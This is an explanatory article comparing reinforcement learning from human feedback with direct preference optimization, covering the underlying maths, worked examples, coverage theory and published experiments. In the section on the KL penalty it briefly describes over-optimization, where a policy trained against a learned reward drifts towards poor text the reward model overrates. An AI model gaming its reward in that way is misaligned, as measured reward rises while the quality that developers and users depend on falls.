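# Reinforcement learning with a learned reward versus direct preference optimization for aligning language models

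## Two ways to train a language model from preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on preference comparisons, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses and a judge's choice of the better one. Both usually begin with a model that developers have trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned to imitate good answers written by people. In RLHF, developers use the comparisons to fit a separate scoring model, called the reward model, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well. In DPO, they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

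Comparisons are attractive because choosing between two drafts is usually much less work than writing an ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, point out that there is rarely one correct example of politeness, tone or harmlessness that a person could write for the model to copy.

Researchers at OpenAI developed the reward-based method for language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and released a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only with supervised learning, were preferred 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from writing longer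 summaries, but most of it remained after controlling for length. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same procedure to many kinds of instructions and produced InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO and showed that a change of variables removes the need for both the reward model and reinforcement learning. The paper reports that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarization and short dialogue. Developers still use both methods, sometimes one after the other on the same model.

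### One comparison and the reward behind it

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replied that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, here called A, to Flan-T5-XXL's, here called B.

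The record shows that A won, but not why. A is more up to date than B, but it is also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. A method that learns from this comparison alone has no information about which of these differences mattered.

To turn wins into numbers, both RLHF and DPO normally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

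P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. This means that comparisons cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms. The derivation of DPO depends on the fact that only differences in reward matter.

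The model also simplifies preferences by reducing everything a judge might care about to one number, and in its basic form it assumes all judges share the same scores. In practice judges disagree, and the labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### Fitting the reward model

A developer following the reward-based method first needs something that can compute r. The usual approach is to take the fine-tuned language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts this reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

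−log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

If the reward model gives the two answers about the South African president equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when A scores 1 point higher and rises to 1.31 when B scores 1 point higher. Over tens of thousands of records, the reward model learns whatever features of the text help predict the preferred answer, whether accuracy, caution or length.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by asking labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields between six and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. They also trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared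 with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

Once the reward model exists, training no longer uses the comparison about the South African president. The next stage needs only prompts. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

### Training the policy against the reward

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, the policy π assigns a probability π(y) to every response y it could write. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model π_ref, is kept during training.

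Training aims to maximize the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

average reward of the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

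Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second is a serious concern because a reward model can give high scores to poor text that is far from its training data, and a policy optimized strongly enough for reward will move towards producing such text. Researchers call this over-optimization, where the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

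Generating a response involves sampling discrete tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. In each update, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each response. These responses may be quite unlike any in the original comparisons. The algorithm then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the score the policy would normally get on that prompt, from the response's score. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next update uses fresh responses.

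Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind both the summarization models and InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value network, an additional network that trains alongside the policy and predicts future reward from the text so far. PPO also limits how far one batch can push the policy. For each token, it tracks the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the sample. With clipping at a typical setting of 0.2, raising a good token's probability brings no further gain once the ratio passes 1.2, nor does lowering a bad token's once the ratio falls below 0.8. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed this clipping for simulated robots and video games. On seven robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, training with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82.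 Without any such limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because one task went very badly.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert counts four models in PPO: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value network, which is itself a large language model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced it, gives two reasons. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 2. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is about 0.82. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing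 by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The policy moves towards the best response and away from the worst, and the middle one has no effect. If all three had scored the same, the policy would have learned nothing from them.

GRPO uses less memory than PPO but needs to sample many responses per prompt (DeepSeek's researchers used 64). PPO for language models normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

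### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same KL-penalized objective and asks for its exact solution. Fix one prompt and suppose that r is known. The policy that maximizes the objective is then

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses.

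The proof is short. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, another chapter of the textbook, writes out every line of it. Expanding the KL term and regrouping turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The policy does not appear in the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum exactly when π equals π_opt.

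This solution had been known for some time, and on its own it is of little practical use. Z is a sum over every text the model could possibly write, which no one can compute. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

So the reward of a response equals β times the log ratio of its probabilities under the optimal policy and the reference model, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. And Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards. Subtract r(B) from r(A) and the constant vanishes, taking the impossible sum with it:

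P(A beats B) = σ( β · log(π_opt(A) / π_ref(A)) − β · log(π_opt(B) / π_ref(B)) ).

This expression does not involve a reward model, so a developer can substitute the policy being trained for π_opt and adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The DPO loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the expression on the right. It has the same form as the reward model's loss, with r(y) replaced by β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which is called the implicit reward. A policy trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a kind of reward model, because the implicit reward gives a score to any response, including those no one has judged.

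For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

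The fourth column adds up to Z, about 2.154, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. Neighbouring log ratios in the last column differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. Adding log Z, about 0.77, to each log ratio gives the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

The optimal policy does not always give the best response, or even give it most often. The third response has the highest reward, but its probability under the reference model is only 0.1, and the penalty discourages raising it much further. A policy that always chose this response would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged reference model has a total of 0.5, and the optimal policy has a total of 0.77. Lowering β weakens the penalty, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. At β = 0.5 the optimal probabilities are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, while at β = 2 they are 0.44, 0.36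 and 0.20, much nearer to the reference probabilities.

To apply DPO to the comparison about the South African president, the developer computes four numbers, the log probabilities of A and of B under the policy and under the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. The gradient step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight equal to the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to B being preferred. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, and to 0.12 when it exceeds B's by 2, so comparisons that the policy already ranks correctly gradually have less effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without the weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

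Direct preference optimization runs much like ordinary supervised training. The policy generates no text during training, and there is no value network to maintain. Lambert notes that developers can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and store them. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both answers become less probable.

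The derivation concerns the best possible policy, but actual training uses limited data and imperfect models. Theoretical work such as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines when the two methods should produce the same policy under these conditions.

### Three differences in one comparison

A developer who switches from PPO to ordinary DPO makes at least three changes at once. The developer drops the explicit reward model, stops training the policy on its own fresh responses, and uses a different algorithm to update it. If one method then beats the other, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible. *DeepSeekMath* similarly sorts training methods by data source, reward function and algorithm.

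An explicit reward model is useful because it can score responses that no person has seen. The comparison about the South African president covers two answers, but a reward model trained on thousands of such comparisons can score a third, such as one that names Ramaphosa without the advice to check. Training can then use that score.

Developers can also choose whether to train offline, on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, or online, on responses sampled from the current policy. In the PRISM example, Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4 wrote the two answers, so a developer training a third model on them offline would be using texts that model might never have produced. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two such gaps between the data and the policy. One exists from the start, when a different model wrote the data, and the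 other develops during training, as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both are problems of coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the trained policy might produce. Guo and colleagues point out that online sampling with a reward model does not fully close the gap, because the reward model itself learned from older responses.

Training can also fall anywhere between fully online and fully offline. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this range by the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Refreshing after every step is fully online training, and never refreshing is offline training. Their experiments also cover intervals of 5, 10 and 100 steps.

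The methods also differ in the optimizer, the rule that converts judgements into parameter updates. PPO and GRPO push directly towards higher expected reward, but they estimate the direction from a limited number of samples, so the estimate is noisy. The DPO loss for a given pair has no such noise, but according to Lanchantin and colleagues, no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

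These three parts can be chosen separately, as in online DPO, which combines DPO's optimizer with online sampling. The current policy generates two or more responses to a prompt, a judge or reward model ranks them, and the policy takes a DPO step on the resulting pair. Guo and colleagues used a large language model as the judge and trained no reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues scored a batch of responses with an existing reward model and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Of the three parts, only the optimizer distinguishes this second version from classic RLHF.

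| Method | What judges responses during training | Where the responses come from | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic RLHF | Reward model | Current policy | PPO or GRPO |
| Offline DPO | The recorded choices | Fixed dataset | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | Reward model or language-model judge | Current policy | DPO loss |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward | A program that checks the answer | Current policy | PPO or GRPO |

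The method in the last row of the table is easy to confuse with RLHF, but it uses a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as a unit test for code or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented training recipe, keeps the RLHF objective and still trains with PPO, but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The method does not use comparisons between responses, so it is neither RLHF in the classic sense nor DPO. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), the check makes both the reward-model stage and DPO's pairwise loss unnecessary.

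Verifiable rewards have been prominent in training models to reason, but their success is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is better than DPO. A program that checks answers removes the fallible reward model, which is one of the main weaknesses of RLHF, so good results in mathematics are little evidence of how PPO would perform with a learned reward on questions of tone or helpfulness. DPO can use checks too. Lanchantin and colleagues built DPO pairs by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. A reward can also be learned from checks. *DeepSeekMath* describes a reward model that scored solutions, but its training labels came from checking whether the final answers were right.

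A program could check whether the answer to the question about the South African president contains the right name, but a developer still needs somebody's preference to learn whether this user welcomed the advice to consult a recent source.

### What control means

People often defend the extra complexity of RLHF by saying it gives developers more control. Every training method gives some control, so here the word means a developer's ability to set, weight or change aspects of a model's behaviour separately from one another.

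Developers have some control over what a model learns before either method begins, through the instructions they give to the people who judge responses. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when judging training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The training instruction shaped the comparisons, so its effect would have carried over to a model trained on the same data with DPO. Reversing that priority afterwards would have meant collecting new judgements, or at least relabelling old ones.

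The training objectives of both methods also include a coefficient, β, which controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. InstructGPT's objective had a second coefficient, γ, which set the weight of continued training on ordinary text. The researchers added this term because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests. The term does not require a reward model, so a developer could add a similar one to DPO.

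Online training also allows developers to control the policy by changing the judge. Using online DPO without a reward model, Guo and colleagues changed the prompt of their language-model judge to favour shorter responses. The average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, with quality still above that of the starting model. So at least some of the control people associate with reinforcement learning comes from being able to change the judge while the policy is still producing new responses.

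A separate reward should have its clearest advantage when one judgement mixes several qualities. The user who preferred GPT-4's answer may have valued the correct name, the caution or both. With explicit rewards, a developer could score accuracy with one model and length with another, weight each score, and adjust the weights later without changing the comparisons. A developer using offline DPO would have to add or remove comparisons until the balance was right.

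## What theory says about when the two methods agree

The derivation of DPO assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters, so it can represent only some distributions, called the policy class. Similarly, a reward model can represent only some ways of scoring responses, called the reward class. Whether RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy depends largely on how the two classes compare and on whether they can express the preferences behind the data.

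### When both methods give the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* contains two theorems on this question. In the simpler one, fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. This theorem leaves out the reference model and sets β to 1, so a policy's implicit reward for a response is the log-probability it gives that response. The reinforcement learning objective replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The central assumption is that the classes match, meaning that the scoring functions available to the reward model are exactly the log-probabilities of the policies in the policy class. The theorem also assumes that every stage of training finds the true optimum.

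The proof has two steps. First, both methods minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on the same comparisons, and when the classes match they minimize it over the same set of functions, so they arrive at the same scores. Second, reinforcement learning looks for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the ideal distribution for those scores, which gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Because the scores are already the log-probabilities of a policy in the class, that policy is the ideal distribution, and reinforcement learning recovers it.

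The other theorem includes the reference model and covers DPO itself. It also assumes realizability, which means that the policy class must contain both the policy with the lowest DPO loss among all possible policies and the policy with the lowest loss when the formula omits the reference model. For simplicity, both proofs assume that each loss has a single minimizer, but the same argument works for sets of minimizers. Neither theorem restricts the number of comparisons or their coverage.

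The paper also gives a more general reason to doubt that learning a reward model first could help. According to the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing a dataset cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A reward model is computed from human comparisons, so it can contain no more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and it may contain less. Fresh responses from the policy add no human judgements, because the reward model scores them. Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the optimal policy without sampling any text, by working backwards from every complete response.

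By this argument, the information available to both methods is limited. The methods can still differ in how well they use that information if any one of the theorems' assumptions fails.

### When one of the models is too weak

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) assume exact optimization and unlimited comparisons, but drop the assumption that the classes are rich enough. They judge each policy by the KL-penalized objective under the true reward.

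| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF can fall short |
| **Policy class is too weak** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO can fall short | Either method can do better |

In practice, the reward and policy model classes are often unequal. Shi and colleagues point to InstructGPT, whose reward model had 6 billion parameters while its largest policy had 175 billion.

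Their example of a weak policy class has three responses, two good ones with a reward of 1 each and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, t, and its probabilities for the two good responses and the bad one are proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It can therefore make one good response more likely than the other, but it can't raise the probability of both, as the optimal policy would.

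Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward shifts the policy toward one of the two good responses. At t = 2, that response has probability 0.87, the other good response has 0.02, and the bad response has 0.12, down from 0.33. With β at 0.1, the objective rises from 0.67 to 0.82. DPO leaves the policy at t = 0, where it started, because its loss is lowest there however large the reward is and however small β is. Comparisons between one good response and the bad one push t up, comparisons between the other good response and the bad one push it down equally, and the two good responses beat each other equally often.

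Collecting new responses during training does not always solve the problem. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to that of RLHF.

In this example DPO does no harm, but Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that it can leave the policy worse than the reference model. A statistical estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers it can give. DPO can choose only among the implicit rewards that the policy class can express. It selects the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the true win rates, weighting each pair of responses by how often that pair appears in the data. The weights make no difference if the class contains the true reward, but otherwise the result depends on which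 pairs the developer collected.

Their example again uses a policy with one adjustable number, but the three responses now have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy can make the middle response more likely only by making the best one less likely, and vice versa. The table shows the case where β is 1 and almost all the comparisons are between the same two responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | DPO, mostly middle against worst | DPO, mostly middle against best |
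|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.20 |

When most comparisons are between the middle response and the worst, DPO correctly learns that the middle one is better. The policy can represent this preference only by making the best response less likely, so its average reward falls below the reference model's, even though the data are plentiful and contain no mistakes. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward cannot lower the average, because keeping the reference model unchanged is always an option and incurs no penalty.

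Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable score for each response in the training data, and a penalty pushes these scores towards combinations that don't change the policy RLHF would choose. The added scores can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so fitting the comparisons no longer distorts the policy. The proof that AuxDPO recovers RLHF's policy applies when β is large, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

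AuxDPO also outperformed DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the AuxDPO version correctly answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. The DPO version answered 27.1% correctly and the original model 25.4%. This supports AuxDPO as an improvement on DPO, but the experiment included only variants of DPO and did not test whether AuxDPO matches RLHF.

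A weak reward class produces the opposite result. Shi and colleagues return to the example of two good responses and a bad one, but now they let the policy be any distribution and require the reward model's score for the bad response to be the average of its scores for the good ones. The best fit gives all three the same score. The reward model therefore loses all the information in the comparisons, as the data processing inequality allows, and reinforcement learning leaves the policy at the reference model. DPO recovers the optimal policy from the same comparisons.

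If both classes are too weak but match each other, the two methods again return the same policy, though not an optimal one. This result needs no realizability assumption, because Shi and colleagues match the reward class to DPO's implicit rewards with the reference model already included. Online DPO can beat both methods in some of these cases, because it can fit the responses that the current policy gives, whereas a limited reward model fits the reference model's responses as well as it can. When the classes are weak and don't match, either method can produce the better policy, even if one class contains the other. A more flexible reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that RLHF will do better.

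Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. An existing model that scores harmlessness stood in for the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layer block and its output layer. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds:

- With a weak policy and a strong reward, RLHF did better than online DPO.
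- With a strong policy and a weak reward model, online DPO did better.
- With both weak, online DPO did better again, which the researchers attribute to how weak the reward model was.
- With both strong, RLHF gained a clear advantage as they increased the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4. Their theory predicts this, because online DPO's objective only approximates the true one and the approximation gets worse for larger rewards.

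The strong-reward condition favored RLHF because it used the harmlessness model itself as the reward, rather than a reward model learned from comparisons. The experiments confirm that the predicted pattern can occur in a language model when researchers impose the weakness, but they cannot establish which weakness, if any, dominates in ordinary training.

Shi and colleagues also use their theory to suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper partly because the reward model was weak, having started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes over the data. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and a weak reward model is only one of several possible reasons for a poor PPO result.

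### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Even if the class of reward models and the class of policies both contain the right answer, one method may need more comparisons to find it. A reward model scores a finished response. Because a policy chooses one token at a time, it also needs a value function, which estimates how the rest of the response will turn out, as PPO's value network does.

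Suppose that a response has two tokens, and that its reward is 1 if the second token is right and 0 if it is wrong. After the first token X, the reference model gets the second one right 90% of the time. After Y, it does so 10% of the time. The reward rule does not involve the first token at all. But the optimal policy should start with X more often, because X usually leads to a better ending. The value of a first token is

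β · log(average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations).

With β = 1, this gives 0.93 for X and 0.16 for Y, and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of X against Y by 2.17. A reward model only has to learn the rule about the second token, but DPO has to fit a policy whose first-token probabilities combine that rule with the reference model's probabilities.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that a policy's next-token probabilities are easy to convert into values, but getting either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. So although DPO's loss looks like a reward model's, DPO has to learn a policy, which is harder than learning a reward. The paper bases on this its hypothesis that RLHF benefits because learning to judge text is easier than learning to generate it.

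Shi and colleagues prove a theorem about this difference for a task with two tokens. Each token has d numerical features, but the reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of the first token's features, with k much smaller than d. They measure the squared error in the predicted reward differences, averaged over the n comparisons. A reward learner that knows at most k features matter can reduce this error to the order of k log d/n. DPO's error is of order d/n, and once n reaches the order of d², no method of estimating the DPO model can do better. DPO can't exploit the sparsity because the first token's value also depends on how the reference model continues, which can make all d features matter.

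With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and a million comparisons, these expressions come to about 0.00007 and 0.001. Ignoring constant factors, the DPO model's error is about 14 times larger.

The result depends on a special construction. The proof fixes the reward model's second-token parameters at their true values, and Shi and colleagues state that the theorems do not directly extend to three or more tokens, though they expect the underlying reason to carry over. The reward learner also has to find the few features that matter, and searching for them can take a lot of computation. A faster learner is only guaranteed an error of order √(k log d/n), which is about 0.008 in the example and worse than the figure for DPO. So where the lower limit on DPO's error applies, the theorem does not show that the faster learner is better, though it may be.

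Ordinary reward-model training uses neither of these estimators. Any advantage in practice would depend on neural networks learning simple reward functions even when training doesn't explicitly favor them. There is some evidence that the rewards are simple. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used only 4.2% to 7.5% of a pretrained model's fixed features.

Another experiment, on GPT-2-large, compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward, using between 1,000 and 9,000 judgments about which response was better or which was safer. As the number of judgments fell, the explicit reward model outperformed the implicit reward on both questions. This fits the theory's prediction about data efficiency, but the experiment did not measure sparsity or check whether the value function was responsible for the difference.

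### Responses that the comparisons leave out

Comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of what a language model might write. Suppose that, besides the two earlier answers about the South African president, A and B, there is one other possible answer, C, which no one has judged. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. In the data, A beats B nine times out of ten.

| Response | Reference model | Policy that leaves C alone | Policy that moves to C |
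|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 1.79 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, which matches the data exactly, so both have the lowest possible DPO loss. The loss does not include C, so it is the same whether a policy gives C 10% or 90% of the time. Although β appears in the loss, it only affects the probability of A relative to B.

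In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to everything the policy generates, including C. For example, a reward model that matches the 90% win rate could give A a reward of 2.2 and B a reward of 0. With β = 1, the policy that moves to C then scores higher on the RLHF objective only if C's reward is above about 3.8, well above the winning answer's 2.2.

But the data don't rule out such a score. A reward model that gave C a score of 6.0 would fit the comparisons just as well, and the policy that moves to C would then be exactly optimal for RLHF. More generally, every policy that minimizes the DPO loss in this example is the RLHF optimum for some reward model that fits the data perfectly. The version of the equivalence theorem for sets of minimizers therefore holds here, although the two methods may still find different minimizers.

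Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO can also find policies that PPO cannot. To prove the second part, they use a reference model that gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and response C a probability of zero. The KL penalty then rules out any policy that gives C a nonzero probability, but a policy that gives C a probability of 90% can still minimize the DPO loss.

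This example requires a probability of exactly zero, and language models normally give every text at least some probability, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. If the reference model gave C a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the reward model would have to score C about 50 points above B before moving to C became optimal for RLHF. The less likely the reference model is to write something, the larger the reward model's mistake has to be. DPO's loss provides no comparable protection.

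Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. The paper's benchmark comparisons are a separate matter because they involve full-sized models and many other differences in training.

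*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns the coverage argument into guarantees. It defines global coverage as a limit on the ratio between the probability any policy could give a response and the probability the reference model gives it. In the example the limit is 10, because the reference model gives C a probability of one tenth. Local coverage sets such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

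DPO provably needs global coverage. Without it, a policy's implicit reward can be accurate on average over the reference model's responses even when the policy's KL divergence from that model is infinite. RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, because the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model then cannot exceed 2R/β. In both cases, the upper bound on the shortfall from the optimal policy grows with the coverage limit multiplied by the square root of the reward's mean squared error.

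Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can fail in the same way as DPO if the scores are not bounded. They consider a bound realistic because developers often clip or normalize rewards. If the developer in the example capped all scores at 2.2, the reward model could at worst rate C as highly as A. RLHF would then give C about 17% of the time, up from 10%.

Capping the scores also makes the reward class differ from DPO's implicit rewards, which have no cap, so the separation does not contradict the equivalence theorems. Song and colleagues show that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if a developer could exclude every policy whose KL divergence exceeds 2R/β. The advantage they identify therefore comes from the bounded reward and the KL limit it implies, not from additional knowledge of what people prefer.

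The guarantees are very loose for language models. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the limit for global coverage would be at least 10³⁰. Local coverage may not be much better, since Song and colleagues note that its limit can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. The theorems are more useful for explaining which method does better than for estimating by how much.

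Gopalan and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that Song and colleagues prove that a bad policy with an accurate implicit reward exists, but not that DPO would select it. The second is that good coverage is not sufficient for DPO to succeed. In the example where DPO lowers the average reward, the reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so coverage is about as good as it can be. Song and colleagues prove that DPO performs well under global coverage, but they assume that its implicit reward is accurate, and the policy in that example is too limited to achieve this.

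The coverage argument suggests a remedy that takes fewer resources than full RLHF. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the recorded comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy. These responses need no labels, and the method needs no reward model. On the Reddit summarization task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. HyPO's win rate was still lower than earlier work had reported for PPO in a similar set-up, so the missing KL penalty probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and PPO.

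Training can also raise the probability of good responses that are missing from the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features lie along a line, so that a change favouring one end disfavours the other. The best response is at one end, and the data contain only comparisons in which the middle response beats the worst. Starting from equal probabilities, moving the policy in the direction of this preference can give probabilities of 0.87 for the best response, 0.12 for the middle one and 0.02 for the worst. The policy has improved even though both responses in the data have become less probable. A fall in the probability of the preferred response, which often occurs during DPO, is therefore not always a sign of failure, because the probability may have moved to a better response.

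### Applying the theorems to large models

All these comparisons between RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley-Terry model or something close to it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that combining many people's judgements can produce cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, examine what changes without this assumption. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can be any distribution, how often each response appears in the comparisons need not affect the optimal policy, but it can for other preferences. Most of their results concern identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that works with win rates directly. They construct preferences with a consistent order from best to worst for which a developer can make the trained policy rank the best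 response anywhere except last, by changing only which responses the comparisons include.

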